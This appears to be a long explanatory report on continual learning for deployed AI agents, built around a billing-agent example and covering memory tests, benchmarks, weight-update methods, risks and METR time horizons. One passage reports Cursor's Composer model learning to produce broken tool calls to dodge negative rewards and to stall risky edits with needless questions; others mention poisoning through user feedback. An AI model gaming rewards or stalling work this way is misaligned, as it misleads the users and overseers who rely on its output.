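Even a single duty can require several skills. To close the books, the agent has to follow a checklist, apply the terms of an occasional unusual contract and wait for late confirmations. It can do this with notes and code. If the total doesn't match the payment provider's records, it has to trace the difference through discounts, tax and refunds, which requires understanding the whole system. If a small difference remains, someone has to decide whether it matters.

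| Competence and billing example | Human evidence | Agent evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and preferences: the contract with odd rounding | J.C. managed with external aids, though they took years to develop | Near-perfect answers to direct questions about the context | Notes suffice |
| Intentions for later: ending a discount in March | Timed alerts work well for people with memory problems | A list of intentions raised a frozen model's score from 68% to 83% | Notes suffice if code tracks them |
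| Written procedures: the month-end checklist | H.D. learned complex procedures by drill | Models follow most stated rules but miss some | Notes suffice, preferably with a program |
| House conventions: how the company's code sets options | Programmers remember meaningful code better than nonsense | Both retrieval and fine-tuning correct errors | Notes suffice for most; weights help |
| Fluent skill: judging thousands of log warnings | S.F. went from 7 to about 80 digits with practice | Fine-tuning does well on new cases of a familiar kind | Weights help |
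| Perception and movement: almost none, apart from scanned documents | Molaison learned mirror drawing without remembering it | Training already covers reading documents | Weights needed for new physical skills, but not here |
| Model of a large system: how discounts affect refunds and revenue | Memorising chess positions didn't enable a novice to play | Long inputs reduce accuracy, but agents managed a huge proof | Unknown |
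| New way of seeing a field: rarely needed | Physics students who knew the laws still sorted by objects | Little direct evidence | Unknown; weights probably needed for a truly new field |
| Judgment with slow feedback: whether a small difference matters | Most expertise experiments gave quick feedback | Little direct evidence | Unknown |

The manager can use the table to divide the work. The agent can start with the duties for which notes are enough, and the engineers can consider a classifier for the log warnings. Until there is better evidence on the relevant unknowns, an engineer should review changes that affect several parts of the system, and someone in finance should decide what to do about unexplained differences. This oversight would take a few hours a month, far less than having engineers do the whole job.

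## How to test whether a deployed agent is learning

After three months, the billing agent resolves complaints faster than it did in its first week. The improvement could have several sources, so it doesn't by itself show that the agent has learned. Old cases may keep coming back, so the agent only has to look up what it did last time. Its notes may also help with cases it has never seen. Or, if the company has been training the model on the agent's work, the model itself may have improved.

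The manager can test recall by asking which customer has odd rounding. Giving the agent an unfamiliar problem and letting it search its notes tests the model and its store together. The manager can test the model alone only by giving it an unfamiliar problem without the notes. Many memory benchmarks test only recall, and Xu and colleagues warn that a system could score almost perfectly on them by keeping better notes, without getting better at new work.

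### Four versions of one agent

The company can build a test from its own records. Engineers set up a copy of the billing software as it stood a year ago and give the agent several hundred old complaints in the order they arrived. They hold back 100 other tasks that combine problems the agent has seen only separately. The old complaints might include some about expired discounts and others about tax changes, while a held-back task concerns a customer whose discount expired in the month the tax rate changed. Four versions of the agent then attempt the held-back tasks.

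| Version | Weights | Store | What its score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Original | Empty | The starting level |
| With store | Original | Notes from the stream | How much the notes help |
| Store withheld | Original | Notes exist, but the agent can't read them | Whether anything besides the notes has changed |
| Updated | Trained on the stream | Tested with and without the notes | What the training added |

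Xu and colleagues have proposed but not run a similar design, called compositional generalization over time, which tests whether success on new combinations rises with experience. It compares an agent that retrieves past cases, one that retrieves summarised rules, one that learns in its weights, and one that combines retrieval with learning in its weights. Each agent takes the test with and without the notes or rules it acquired.

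All versions of the agent need the same experience and the same budget for computing, storage and time. Training costs money, and a frozen agent could use the same budget to reorganise its notes or attempt each task twice.

If an agent's weights are frozen, removing its notes makes it the same as a fresh agent, so the two scores should differ only by chance. A larger difference means something is wrong with the test. The harness may still prompt the agent to read a progress file that isn't there, or the provider may have changed the model. The agent may also have left helpful comments in the code. These count as part of its store, so the engineers should restore the original code too.

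The engineers should also stop the agent from adding notes during the test. Otherwise it could learn from the early tasks and do better on the later ones. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) lets an agent build its memory on one stream of tasks, then freezes the memory for a separate test.

### A worked example

Suppose the fresh agent completes 50 of the 100 held-back tasks, the agent with its store completes 68, and the agent with its store withheld completes 50. The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary by chance. For the difference between 68% and 50%, it is

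√(0.68 × 0.32/100 + 0.50 × 0.50/100) ≈ 0.068,

or 6.8 percentage points. The 18-point gain is therefore about 2.6 standard errors. If the store made no difference, a gap this large would turn up less than once in 100 tests. The gain disappears along with the notes, so it belongs to the store.

The manager still has good reason to value it. If the agent will have its notes throughout the six months, 68% is the better guide to how well it will perform. The 50% matters if the notes become unavailable or if someone claims that the agent has become a better engineer.

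A test of this size is less useful for judging retraining. Suppose a copy with updated weights attempts 60 tasks without notes and scores 10 points higher than the fresh agent. That lead is only about 1.4 standard errors. Measuring the difference to within 5 points either way would take about 770 tasks for each version. The engineers should also compare the updated and original models with the notes available, since training might mainly improve how the model uses them.

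Giving every version the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. If the store turns 24 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures, the net gain is still 18 points, but the standard error falls to about 5.2. Total accuracy hides new failures like these six, so *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) reports gains and regressions separately.

Withholding the store can also show whether an agent keeps failing because of its notes. *Honest Lying* (2026) describes 16 simulated household tasks on which an agent running an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had got stuck. When the researchers wiped its memory before every attempt, it solved two of the tasks on the first try, although it had needed seven and eight attempts with its notes. It still hadn't solved the other 14 after ten attempts, so those tasks were probably too hard for it.

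These calculations treat the 100 tasks as independent, but all of them depend on one store, and a single bad note could spoil many. The engineers should therefore repeat the whole stream several times, starting each time with an empty store. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (Son, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated runs of one system showed about twice the uncertainty calculated from single runs. If that were true here, the 18-point gain would be only 1.3 standard errors.

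### What memory tests measure

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) introduces MemoryAgentBench, which gives an agent a long history piece by piece and then tests it with questions about that history. The histories run from about 100,000 to 1.4 million tokens, and the questions cover four abilities. GPT-5-mini had the best overall score, 60.6%.

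| Ability | Examples from the test | GPT-5-mini's score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate retrieval | Finding a fact in documents or old conversations | 74.4% |
| Test-time learning | Sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types, recommending films | 48.6% |
| Long-range understanding | Summarising a novel, solving a detective story | 66.2% |
| Selective forgetting | Using the newer of two conflicting facts | 53.0% |

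The averages hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5-mini got 84% on the sorting tasks and 13% on film recommendations. When a question depended on several facts that might have changed, GPT-5-mini was right 28% of the time, and no other system did better. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

In this benchmark, "test-time learning" means using thousands of examples that the agent has read. It doesn't include an agent that never saw them, so the scores combine what the model already knew with what it got from the examples. The scores are useful for choosing a memory system but don't show how much an agent has improved.

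Psychologists can't inspect a person's memory directly, so they vary what people learn and observe their answers. Ding and Wu (2026) apply four such methods to agents' memory stores in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*.

- **Interference.** People learn one partner for a word and then another, as in the word-pair lists that neural networks forget so badly. An agent should know both the new tax rate and the one that applied in March, in case it has to correct an old invoice.
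- **Misinformation.** Misleading details that people hear after an event can distort their memory of it. An agent should treat a correction from finance differently from a customer's claim that someone promised them 20% off.
- **Consolidation strength.** Well-practised memories are harder to disrupt. A contract term that finance has confirmed five times should survive one doubtful remark.
- **Reconsolidation.** Recalling a settled memory can make it changeable for a while. The test brings up an old fact just before new evidence arrives, to see whether the agent then accepts weak evidence too easily.

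In a test of six memory systems on 56 short invented histories, scores ranged from 41.5% for Mem0 to 88.4% for A-MEM. A model that read each history in full scored 88.8%. The overall scores of LangMem (65.2%) and Graphiti (62.5%) were close enough that the difference could be due to chance. But Graphiti gave the previous value of a changed fact correctly 96% of the time, compared with 68% for LangMem, while LangMem did better on current values, 80% to 66%. A company that often has to correct old invoices might prefer Graphiti despite its lower overall score.

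Most systems were worse at identifying where a fact came from. Mem0 identified the source correctly 18% of the time, compared with 66% for the model that read everything. Ding and Wu checked the errors by hand and found that the systems with the most errors had often discarded the source when they wrote the memory, so no later search could recover it. For example, an agent can't tell whether to pay a promised refund if its memory records the promise but not who made it.

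Some classic human tests are too easy for agents. In one, people study a list of words such as "bed, rest, awake" and later say they studied the related word "sleep", which wasn't on the list, about as often as the words that were. The agent in *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) never made this mistake. It also recalled at least 93% of an ordered list, so the researchers couldn't check whether it remembers the beginning and end best, as people do. Such results show that the agent's memory store doesn't share certain human weaknesses, but not that the agent learns from experience.

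### Do agents improve over a stream of tasks?

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, come closer to the comparison the manager needs. Their benchmark is unrelated to CL-bench, despite the name. It has six streams of related tasks, and each system attempts every task both with its accumulated experience and from a fresh start. They express the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

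(score with experience − fresh score)/(maximum score − fresh score).

In the billing example, this is (68 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 36%.

One stream has 40 questions about an unfamiliar shop database with obscure labels. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers this needs fewer exploratory queries later. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

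The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, captured 25.4% of the possible improvement. The same model with a notepad reached 18.2%. GPT-5.4 reached 20.1% with plain context. With ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, it reached 8.6% and cost more than three times as much. These models are no longer the latest. Each stream has only tens of tasks, so keeping a full history in context is more practical there than in six months of billing work. The best system gained little on the stream about adapting to a codebase, which is the stream most like the billing job. The researchers didn't test any system that updates its weights.

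The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses newer models and more realistic office work. It has 120 jobs with five assignments each, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. In one job, the agent works out which bug fixes a chip design needs, then uses that list in later assignments to test and document the chip. Claude Opus 5 did best. It passed 42% of assignments when it had one attempt at each and 48% when it could revise its work after feedback. It completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 jobs.

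The benchmark shows that such jobs are still hard for agents with frozen weights, but it doesn't measure how much the agents learn. The CLE Team point out that measuring this would require a matched run with the agent's knowledge reset before each job. The harness also made a difference, as six models passed an average of 28% of assignments in one harness and 17% in another, with the same weights and the same chance to revise.

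In ordinary programming tests, memory often does not improve an agent's performance. In *VibeMemBench* (2026), memory systems failed to beat the same agent without memory in 11 of 12 comparisons. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) examined 8,000 software repair attempts by agents with memory. Success rates stayed within 0.4 points of the rate without memory.

In one study, an AI judge checked whether each note an agent received was relevant, whether the agent could already see the same information, and whether it acted on the note. Most notes were irrelevant, and agents ignored between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones, depending on the memory system. The notes agents used helped far more often than they misled. Engineers can use this kind of check to decide whether to fix the search, the notes or the way the agent uses them.

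A better-organised memory store can improve an agent's performance. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) ran agents through 12 rounds of code repairs from recurring families. An agent that kept separate lessons for each family scored 5.5 points higher on average than one that never updated its memory. The advantage disappeared when all families shared one memory. Because the families kept recurring, the result provides little evidence about new kinds of repair.

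Gains from memory can also reverse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents solved a long series of grid puzzles and managed their own notes. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. With memory, it peaked at 80% but had fallen to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%. In related experiments, repeated rewriting removed details and merged unrelated lessons, and agents that kept the raw records did better. The manager should therefore repeat the test every month or two instead of relying on one good result.

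### How the test can mislead

The store may already contain the answers. Son and colleagues found that all 100 questions in one of their runs had a stored record from earlier runs of the same test. The engineers can check for this by searching the store for each held-back task before the test. They should also block the agent's access to later versions of the software, which contain the real fixes.

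The opposite problem is a store that the agent never reads. Son and colleagues discovered that their system had been saving records without using them, so every earlier comparison of "memory" with "no memory" had compared two agents without memory. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, checked for such faults before their main experiment. They confirmed that scores fell when they removed or corrupted the memory, and recovered when they supplied the right evidence. These checks exposed four bugs.

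Small differences between versions can look like learning. Son and colleagues once measured a 37-point gain from memory, but almost all of it came from a correction to how the program read multiple-choice answers, which they had made only in the version with memory. When both versions had the correction, the gain was 1 point. They had also always run the version with memory first, while their servers became slower over several days. The engineers should therefore alternate which version runs first.

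The choice of tasks matters just as much. If a held-back complaint is nearly identical to an old one, the agent can copy its earlier answer, and the test measures recall. If the tasks have nothing in common, even a good memory can't help. Son and colleagues argue that this makes most collections of separate questions unsuitable for testing memory. In their own tests, only about a quarter of the questions had an earlier record similar enough for the system to retrieve.

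Even within one field, a note may be useful only rarely. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) therefore compares tasks for which a memory contains part of the answer with similar tasks for which it doesn't. The billing test could do the same. If notes on discounts improve refund tasks that have nothing to do with discounts, something other than the notes' content is probably causing the improvement.

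Notes may also help mainly with the easy tasks. Suppose the engineers rated 60 of the 100 tasks easy and 40 hard before the test. With the store, the agent might go from 42 to 58 successes on the easy tasks and from 8 to 10 on the hard ones. The total would rise from 50 to 68, but the agent would be hardly better at the work that worries the manager most, such as tracing a difference at month-end.

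Finally, the company may switch to a new model midway. A higher score in month six could then come from the model, the notes or how well they fit together. The engineers therefore need to compare the new model's scores with the notes and with an empty store. Goyal and Ray had two small open models answer questions from each other's summarised notes. Compared with using a model's own notes, this changed accuracy by 10 to 13 points, up in one case and down in the other. Repairing inherited notes without the original records never restored 90% of what the new model achieved with its own notes. With the original records, repairs reached that level in 34 of 48 cases for one direction of the switch.

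## Ways to write experience into weights, and what they cost

Suppose the billing agent fails its test on log warnings, raising too many false alarms even with a good guide in its notes. If the company wants to fix this by training, it must decide what to train on, which weights to change, how often to train and who should get the result. The sensible choices depend on the weakness the company is trying to fix.

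| Weakness | Training data | Weights to change | How often | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms about log warnings | Past warnings and what came of them | A separate classifier or an adapter | When false alarms rise | This company |
| Breaking the company's coding conventions | Code changes that engineers accepted | An adapter | Every few months | This company |
| Repeating mistakes one engineer keeps correcting | That engineer's sessions | A personal adapter | Nightly or weekly | One user |
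| Writing poor notes | Jobs from many companies | The whole model | With each new release | Everyone |

### Turning experience into training data

Logs and transcripts make poor training data on their own, partly because of the reversal curse, so many newer methods first have a model rewrite each lesson as questions and answers.

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, tested a nightly version of this on ten simulated software projects.

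1. Claude Sonnet 4 went through the transcripts three times and listed what was worth remembering.
2. For each item, it wrote 20 short conversations in which the item might come up again.
3. The researchers trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on these conversations. There were about 18,000 per project.

Training took 1.5 hours on a data-centre chip or 8.2 hours on a consumer one. The whole process cost about $5 per user per night.

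The researchers compared the adapter with repeated compaction. Each project began with a conversation of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens. They replaced it with a summary one-sixth as long, added about 60,000 tokens of new work, and ran this cycle three times. They then asked 1,146 questions about the original conversations.

| What the model could use | User's preferences | Corrections of past mistakes | Project facts | All questions |
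|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 9% | 8% | 12% |
| Third summary and the latest work | 62% | 36% | 32% | 37% |
| Adapter alone | 94% | 75% | 78% | 80% |
| Full original conversation | 91% | 93% | 89% | 90% |

The adapter clearly beat repeated compaction. But most agents can search an external store, and Dennis and colleagues did not test retrieval. Their first step produced a list of about 900 items per project, which would fit easily in a searchable file. A fairer comparison would let the model with the summary search that list. The four conversations in a project also total only about 240,000 tokens, so a model with a million-token window wouldn't have needed compaction. The questions had the same short format as the training data, so the results show good recall but give little evidence about performance on new kinds of problem.

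Google's sleep framework, described in *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), trains the model to write better study material for itself. The process has two stages, loosely modelled on the stages of human sleep.

1. **Consolidation.** The model gains some new weights in parts of the network that change slowly. The smaller version, which has the recent material available, acts as a teacher, and the enlarged version trains to reproduce its outputs. Much of the new learning can then go into weights that hold nothing else.
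2. **Dreaming.** The model writes texts about the recent material, with randomly chosen, unrelated parts of the network switched on so that it makes unusual connections. The system keeps the texts likely to change the model most, along with a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. It then rewards the model for texts that improved a copy's answers.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 200 short passages, then asked it 974 questions without showing the passages again. The untrained model answered 31.9% correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning left it at 32.0%, so it had learned almost nothing it could use. SEAL, an earlier method that also rewards a model for writing useful study material, reached 43.2%, and the full sleep framework reached 46.2%. Without dreaming, the framework scored 36.2%, so most of its gain came from the better training data that dreaming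 produced.

Consolidation helped more when the model had to learn two languages it had never seen, Manchu and then Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, its translation quality fell back almost to where it had started. After three rounds of consolidation, the model did nearly as well as one that had learned only one of the languages.

The models in these experiments were small, mostly between 1 and 8 billion weights. The best-looking result, 80% against SEAL's 72.5% on abstract puzzles, comes from only eight test puzzles. The test with 200 passages didn't include a comparison with a model that could search them, which would probably have scored far higher.

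### Choosing which weights to change

A company could retrain every weight, but this is expensive and puts everything the model knows at risk. *Cortex* (Zhang, He et al., 2026), a system from ByteDance and two Chinese universities, moves the contents of a document into the weights by changing only a small part of each layer.

1. With the document in its context, the model writes questions for which the document might be useful, and answers them.
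2. A copy of the model trains to give the same answers without the document. It also has to match the original's internal activity, layer by layer.
3. Training adjusts only newly added weights in the feed-forward layers, which seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. One variant adds small corrections to the existing weights, and the other adds a few new units beside them.
4. When another document arrives, the earlier additions stay fixed. The system also replays old questions, with answers from the model as it was just before the update.

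Zhang and colleagues measure success by the share of the document's benefit that remains once the document is gone:

(score after training − original score)/(original score with the document − original score).

Suppose the billing agent classifies 50% of log warnings correctly without its guide and 80% with it. If it gets 74% after training, again without the guide, it has kept 24 of the 30 points that the guide added, or 80% of the gain. A second measure, the retention rate, is the updated model's score on other tasks as a share of its original score on them.

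In one experiment, a model with 14 billion weights was taught 50 facts, one after another. The variant with new units kept 88.9% of the benefit and 99.8% of the model's other performance. The best of five older editing methods kept 28.5% of the benefit. Four of the five damaged the model so badly that more than 85% of its answers got stuck in repetition or ran to the length limit.

*Cortex* did less well on some harder tasks. When a model with 20 billion weights learned to use 15 new software packages, it kept 91–93% of the benefit if it learned them separately, but only 45–59% if it learned them all at once. On simulated household tasks, the same model gained about as much from either variant as from having the advice in its context. However, the variant that corrected existing weights reduced the model's performance on other tasks by 77%, while the other variant reduced it by 5%.

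The test closest to handling billing complaints was a set of customer-service tasks, including some for airlines and shops. The original model completed 60.3% of them, or 64.7% with a summary of past experience in its context. After training, the two variants completed 62.0% and 56.3%. These differences are hard to interpret because the summary had helped little, but they give a company no reason to replace the summary with training.

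In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the model selects which of its layers will store each passage. Given a passage, Qwen2.5-7B lists up to ten of its 28 layers, and the system trains an adapter on those layers and merges it into the model. To train the model to select well, the researchers tried ten sets of layers for each passage and rewarded the ones that taught the model the new passage with the least damage to what it had learned from earlier ones.

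After updates on 100 passages in a row, the model correctly answered 20.5% of the questions about earlier passages, compared with 1.3% for a model updated with SEAL. The original model, which had never seen the passages, answered 28.2% correctly, so even the better method left the model less accurate on these questions than it was before the updates.

Choosing which layers to change wasn't the main reason for the better retention. A version that always changed the last ten layers retained 20.1%, although it learned less from each new passage. *Cortex* probably did better on its 50 facts partly because it replayed old questions, which the self-consolidating model didn't, and partly because earlier additions stayed fixed. The two tests also used different models and questions, so we can't tell from them how much each factor mattered.

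### How often to update

Daily updates let an agent use yesterday's lessons today, but they give errors more chances to build up. Dennis and colleagues avoided this by training a fresh adapter on the whole history each time. Training on four sessions took them 1.5 hours. At that rate, training on 180 daily sessions would take about 68 hours, which is too long to repeat every night on the same chip.

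Suri and Manocha make each update almost instant with a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. They train it once, on simulated histories drawn from a collection of about 900,000. After that, it can store a new session without further training.

1. The model reads the session, and the hypernetwork condenses the resulting internal activity into a fixed number of slots, each holding a list of numbers.
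2. It updates each slot by mixing old and new. Apart from a rescaling step, the new value is (1 − g)Q + gx, where Q is the old value, x is the new information and g is a number between 0 and 1.
3. It converts the slots into an adapter in a single pass.

The change in a slot is therefore g(x − Q), the same rule that updated the weight tracking an average in the account of catastrophic forgetting, but the hypernetwork sets the learning rate g separately for each slot and session. A slot that holds a lasting fact can have a g close to 0, while one that holds a customer's current address can have a g close to 1 when the customer moves.

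With Qwen3-4B, storing a long conversation this way took about 10 seconds. Mem0, which has a language model extract facts as text, took 201 seconds, and A-Mem took 26 minutes. But every model needs its own hypernetwork, so a company that switched models halfway through the six months would have to train a new hypernetwork or wait for someone else to train one.

Han (2026), in *Memory Depth, Not Memory Access*, makes updates rare instead of fast. The system considers each event and trains on it only if it is both surprising and relevant to the user's lasting goals. It calculates

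score = σ(s − m) × σ(10(v − 0.5)),

where s measures how surprising the event is to the model, m is that user's typical level of surprise, and v is the event's similarity to the user's goals. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. An event goes into a buffer if its score is above 0.5, and the system trains on the buffer when it is full.

Suppose a manager tells the agent never to issue a refund without approval. If v is 0.9 and the surprise is 1 above the typical level, the score is 0.73 × 0.98 = 0.72, so the system stores the instruction. If the manager repeats it and it is now only as surprising as a typical event, the score falls to 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49, and the system doesn't store the repetition. The system doesn't store a surprising remark about the weather either, because its v is low.

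The system updated the weights only two or three times per 200 events. The choice of events mattered as well as the number. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, training on the same number of randomly chosen events preserved goals less well (59% against 79%). The amount of training on the chosen events also mattered. On Mistral-7B, five training steps per update gave a score of 35%, worse than chance, while two steps gave 80%. A company would have to find the right setting again for each model.

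### Where text memory won

The direct comparisons favour different methods for different tasks.

| Test and model | Text memory | Updated weights alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from software projects, Qwen2.5-7B (Dennis and colleagues) | 37% after three compactions, 90% with the full conversation | 80% | Not tested |
| Recent facts, TinyLlama (Han) | 97% with retrieval | 48% | 98% |
| Keeping to a goal, TinyLlama (Han) | 40% with retrieval | 83% | 77% |
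| Questions about long conversations, Qwen3-4B (Suri and Manocha) | 41% with simple retrieval, 50% with Mem0 | 22% | 52% |
| Questions about long documents, Qwen2.5-7B (Wang and colleagues) | 36% with the full document or a summary | 37% | Not tested |

Retrieval handled particular facts much better than weights did wherever researchers compared the two. On a second benchmark, with the same Qwen model, Mem0 scored 50% and the hypernetwork combined with retrieval scored 43%, though this difference could be chance. The 1-point lead for weights on long documents is also too small to mean anything, because that test had only 20 documents.

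Han concludes that retrieval is the right tool for facts, while weights are useful for durable behaviour such as keeping to a goal. In the test, each simulated user had a lasting goal but also made passing requests that contradicted it. Retrieval, which returned the three stored events most similar to the question, scored about 40%. This was below chance, perhaps because those events often included the contradictory requests.

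This is good evidence that an agent shouldn't rely on searching to keep following a goal, but weaker evidence for changing the weights, because a harness can put the goal in the standing instructions, where the model reads it at every step. Han also found that the trained behaviour didn't reliably carry over to reworded questions. The people with amnesia who learned LOCK for only one wording had the same difficulty.

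None of these comparisons tests habits that nobody can put into words, where training the weights should have a clearer advantage. They also use small models, which may be worse than current ones at both using long contexts and learning from further training.

### What can go wrong

Forgetting is the best-known problem, but a long history can also be too noisy to learn from. After Suri and Manocha fine-tuned all the weights of three models on conversations, the models answered 33–39% of questions correctly on one benchmark, but only 5–8% on another, whose histories were about four and a half times as long. The adapters from the hypernetwork were steadier but still poor, at about 15% on the longer histories. Six months of billing complaints would be much longer still.

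Training on real users' reactions can teach a model bad behavior. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, retrains its Composer model on how people respond to the model's work. According to daily.dev, the model learned to produce broken tool calls because this let it avoid negative rewards. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. A billing agent trained to minimize customer complaints about its decisions might likewise learn to put off decisions by asking for more documents.

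Users can also teach a model bad lessons on purpose. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* warns that bad actors could easily make a model racist if it updated on every piece of feedback. In the billing case, if a few customers kept insisting that a certain fee is always refundable, the agent might start to treat that as true.

Mistakes and private data are harder to remove from weights than from notes. An engineer can search a store of notes for a customer's name and delete every entry that contains it, but can't search weights this way. Training a model not to reveal something has side effects. When Zhang and colleagues trained models to stop answering questions about particular subjects, the models' scores on closely related questions fell by about 9 to 20 points. They add that the missing answers don't prove the knowledge is gone.

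Outdated lessons cause similar trouble. In a test on facts that had changed, Han's system avoided the old information in 95 of 222 cases, compared with 91 for the untrained model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So if the tax rate changes in April, the agent may keep using the old rate even after the company has trained it on the new one.

Weights are also harder to audit than notes. If an agent wrongly approves a refund because of a note, the engineers can read the note and see who wrote it. If the error comes from last month's training, they may have to retrain the agent without some of the data to find the cause. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes learning through text as relatively cheap, easy to inspect and reversible, and treats regular weight updates as a matter of trust as well as technology.

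Safety tests also become less informative. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that an agent that learns on the job has different weights in month six from the ones its developers evaluated. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* says that many current alignment methods assume a single model that stays the same. Dennis and colleagues did not measure whether their adapters made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

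Notes can also change how an agent behaves after its safety tests, so freezing the weights doesn't fully solve this problem. But engineers can read the notes, remove them, and run the original tests again.

### Safeguards and their limits

**Replay** limits forgetting but normally requires keeping old material, which may conflict with a promise to delete customers' data. *Cortex* keeps only the old questions, but if the model has learned a wrong answer to one of them, replay will reinforce that answer.

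**Separate adapters** leave the original weights untouched, so a company can remove an adapter and get the original model back. They also keep customers' data apart. Han measured how far one user's messages influenced the model's behaviour towards another user. On Mistral-7B, this contamination was almost total when both users' messages were in one searchable store, and just as bad with the training setting that best preserved goals. Companies should therefore keep customers' data separate whichever kind of memory they use. An adapter can still do harm while attached. The *Cortex* variant that lost 77% of the model's other performance also left the original weights unchanged.

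**Rollback** means returning to an earlier version. Suppose a fraudster's messages get into the billing agent's training in week 3 and someone notices in week 10. The company can restore the adapter from week 2, but the agent then also loses eight weeks of good lessons. To recover them, the company has to retrain on the original records without the fraudster's messages, so even an agent that learns in its weights needs a good external store.

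**Regression tests** check that an update hasn't broken anything that used to work. Before each update, the engineers could run the agent on a fixed set of old complaints and requests it should refuse. Such a test can miss rare faults. If an update breaks 1% of cases, a random sample of 200 will include none of them 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). A random sample might also leave out month-end closings and unusual contracts because they are rare, so the engineers should include them deliberately.

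All of this work has to be repeated after every update, which is another reason to use a separate classifier for the log warnings.

### Retraining one model for everyone

A developer can also train the next version of its model on experience gathered from many users, then release it to all of them. People have nothing like this shared form of consolidation. An engineer can write a manual or train a colleague, but can't pass on six months of practice overnight. If training on the records of a thousand companies makes a model better at closing the books, every other customer gets the improvement when the new version is released.

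Pooling also reduces noise, since a thousand companies supply 6,000 month-ends in six months, while one company supplies only six. It also leaves the developer with only one model to test thoroughly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reports a step toward more thorough testing, though OpenAI had not yet named any partners or said what access they would get.

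A shared model won't learn everything a company wants it to. The contract with odd rounding appears only in one company's records, and no developer should train it into a model that the company's competitors use. Repeated training also requires the developer to preserve earlier abilities, choose which history to keep, and control what each new version inherits, according to AI Engineer.

Cursor's retraining is the clearest example of this approach in commercial use. It turns billions of tokens of real interactions into rewards and can produce a new version every five hours. At that rate, Cursor would produce more than 850 versions in six months, too many for anyone to study each one closely. Daily Dose of Data Science describes a test on live traffic in which the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small,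 but they were measured on real work rather than a benchmark.

The largest laboratories also release models often. Last Week in AI (2026) describes five from Anthropic and OpenAI within a few weeks, with GPT-6.1 Sol following GPT-6 Sol after seven days. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic also had three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, which is less than people often assume. A large laboratory can afford that much computation, but it costs far more than a company with one billing system could pay.

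A new model may be better than the last because of new data from elsewhere, better methods or more computing power, so frequent releases don't show that the models learned from customers' work. The developer would have to say what it trained on, or compare models trained with and without the customers' data, before anyone could credit the improvement to that data.

The weights of the leading general-purpose models have stayed fixed within each release. Lawfare wrote in February 2026 that continual learning was not yet part of frontier models, and in March Transformer described their weights as frozen after deployment. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which presented a new method on October 27, still called deployed models "largely static". A company that wants its agent's weights to reflect its own log warnings therefore has to arrange the training itself.

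## What this means for forecasts of agent autonomy

If the billing agent falls short today, the company can pay to train it or wait for a better model. Waiting makes sense only if better models are likely to close the gap soon. The most widely cited evidence on how fast agents improve comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR measures agents' time horizons based on how long people take to do the same tasks, but the people it timed mostly didn't know the projects they were working on. This makes the time horizons hard to apply to a job that experienced engineers have done for years.

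### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt affects less.
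3. Each agent attempts every task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success p on a task of length t:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is higher for more capable agents, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup>.

Horizons shrink quickly when a job requires more reliability. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and β is 0.7, a value chosen only for illustration.

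| Required success rate | Longest task that meets it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 10 hours |
| 95% | 2.2 hours |
| 99% | 25 minutes |

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons, but a company sending invoices cares most about horizons at higher success rates, such as 99%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

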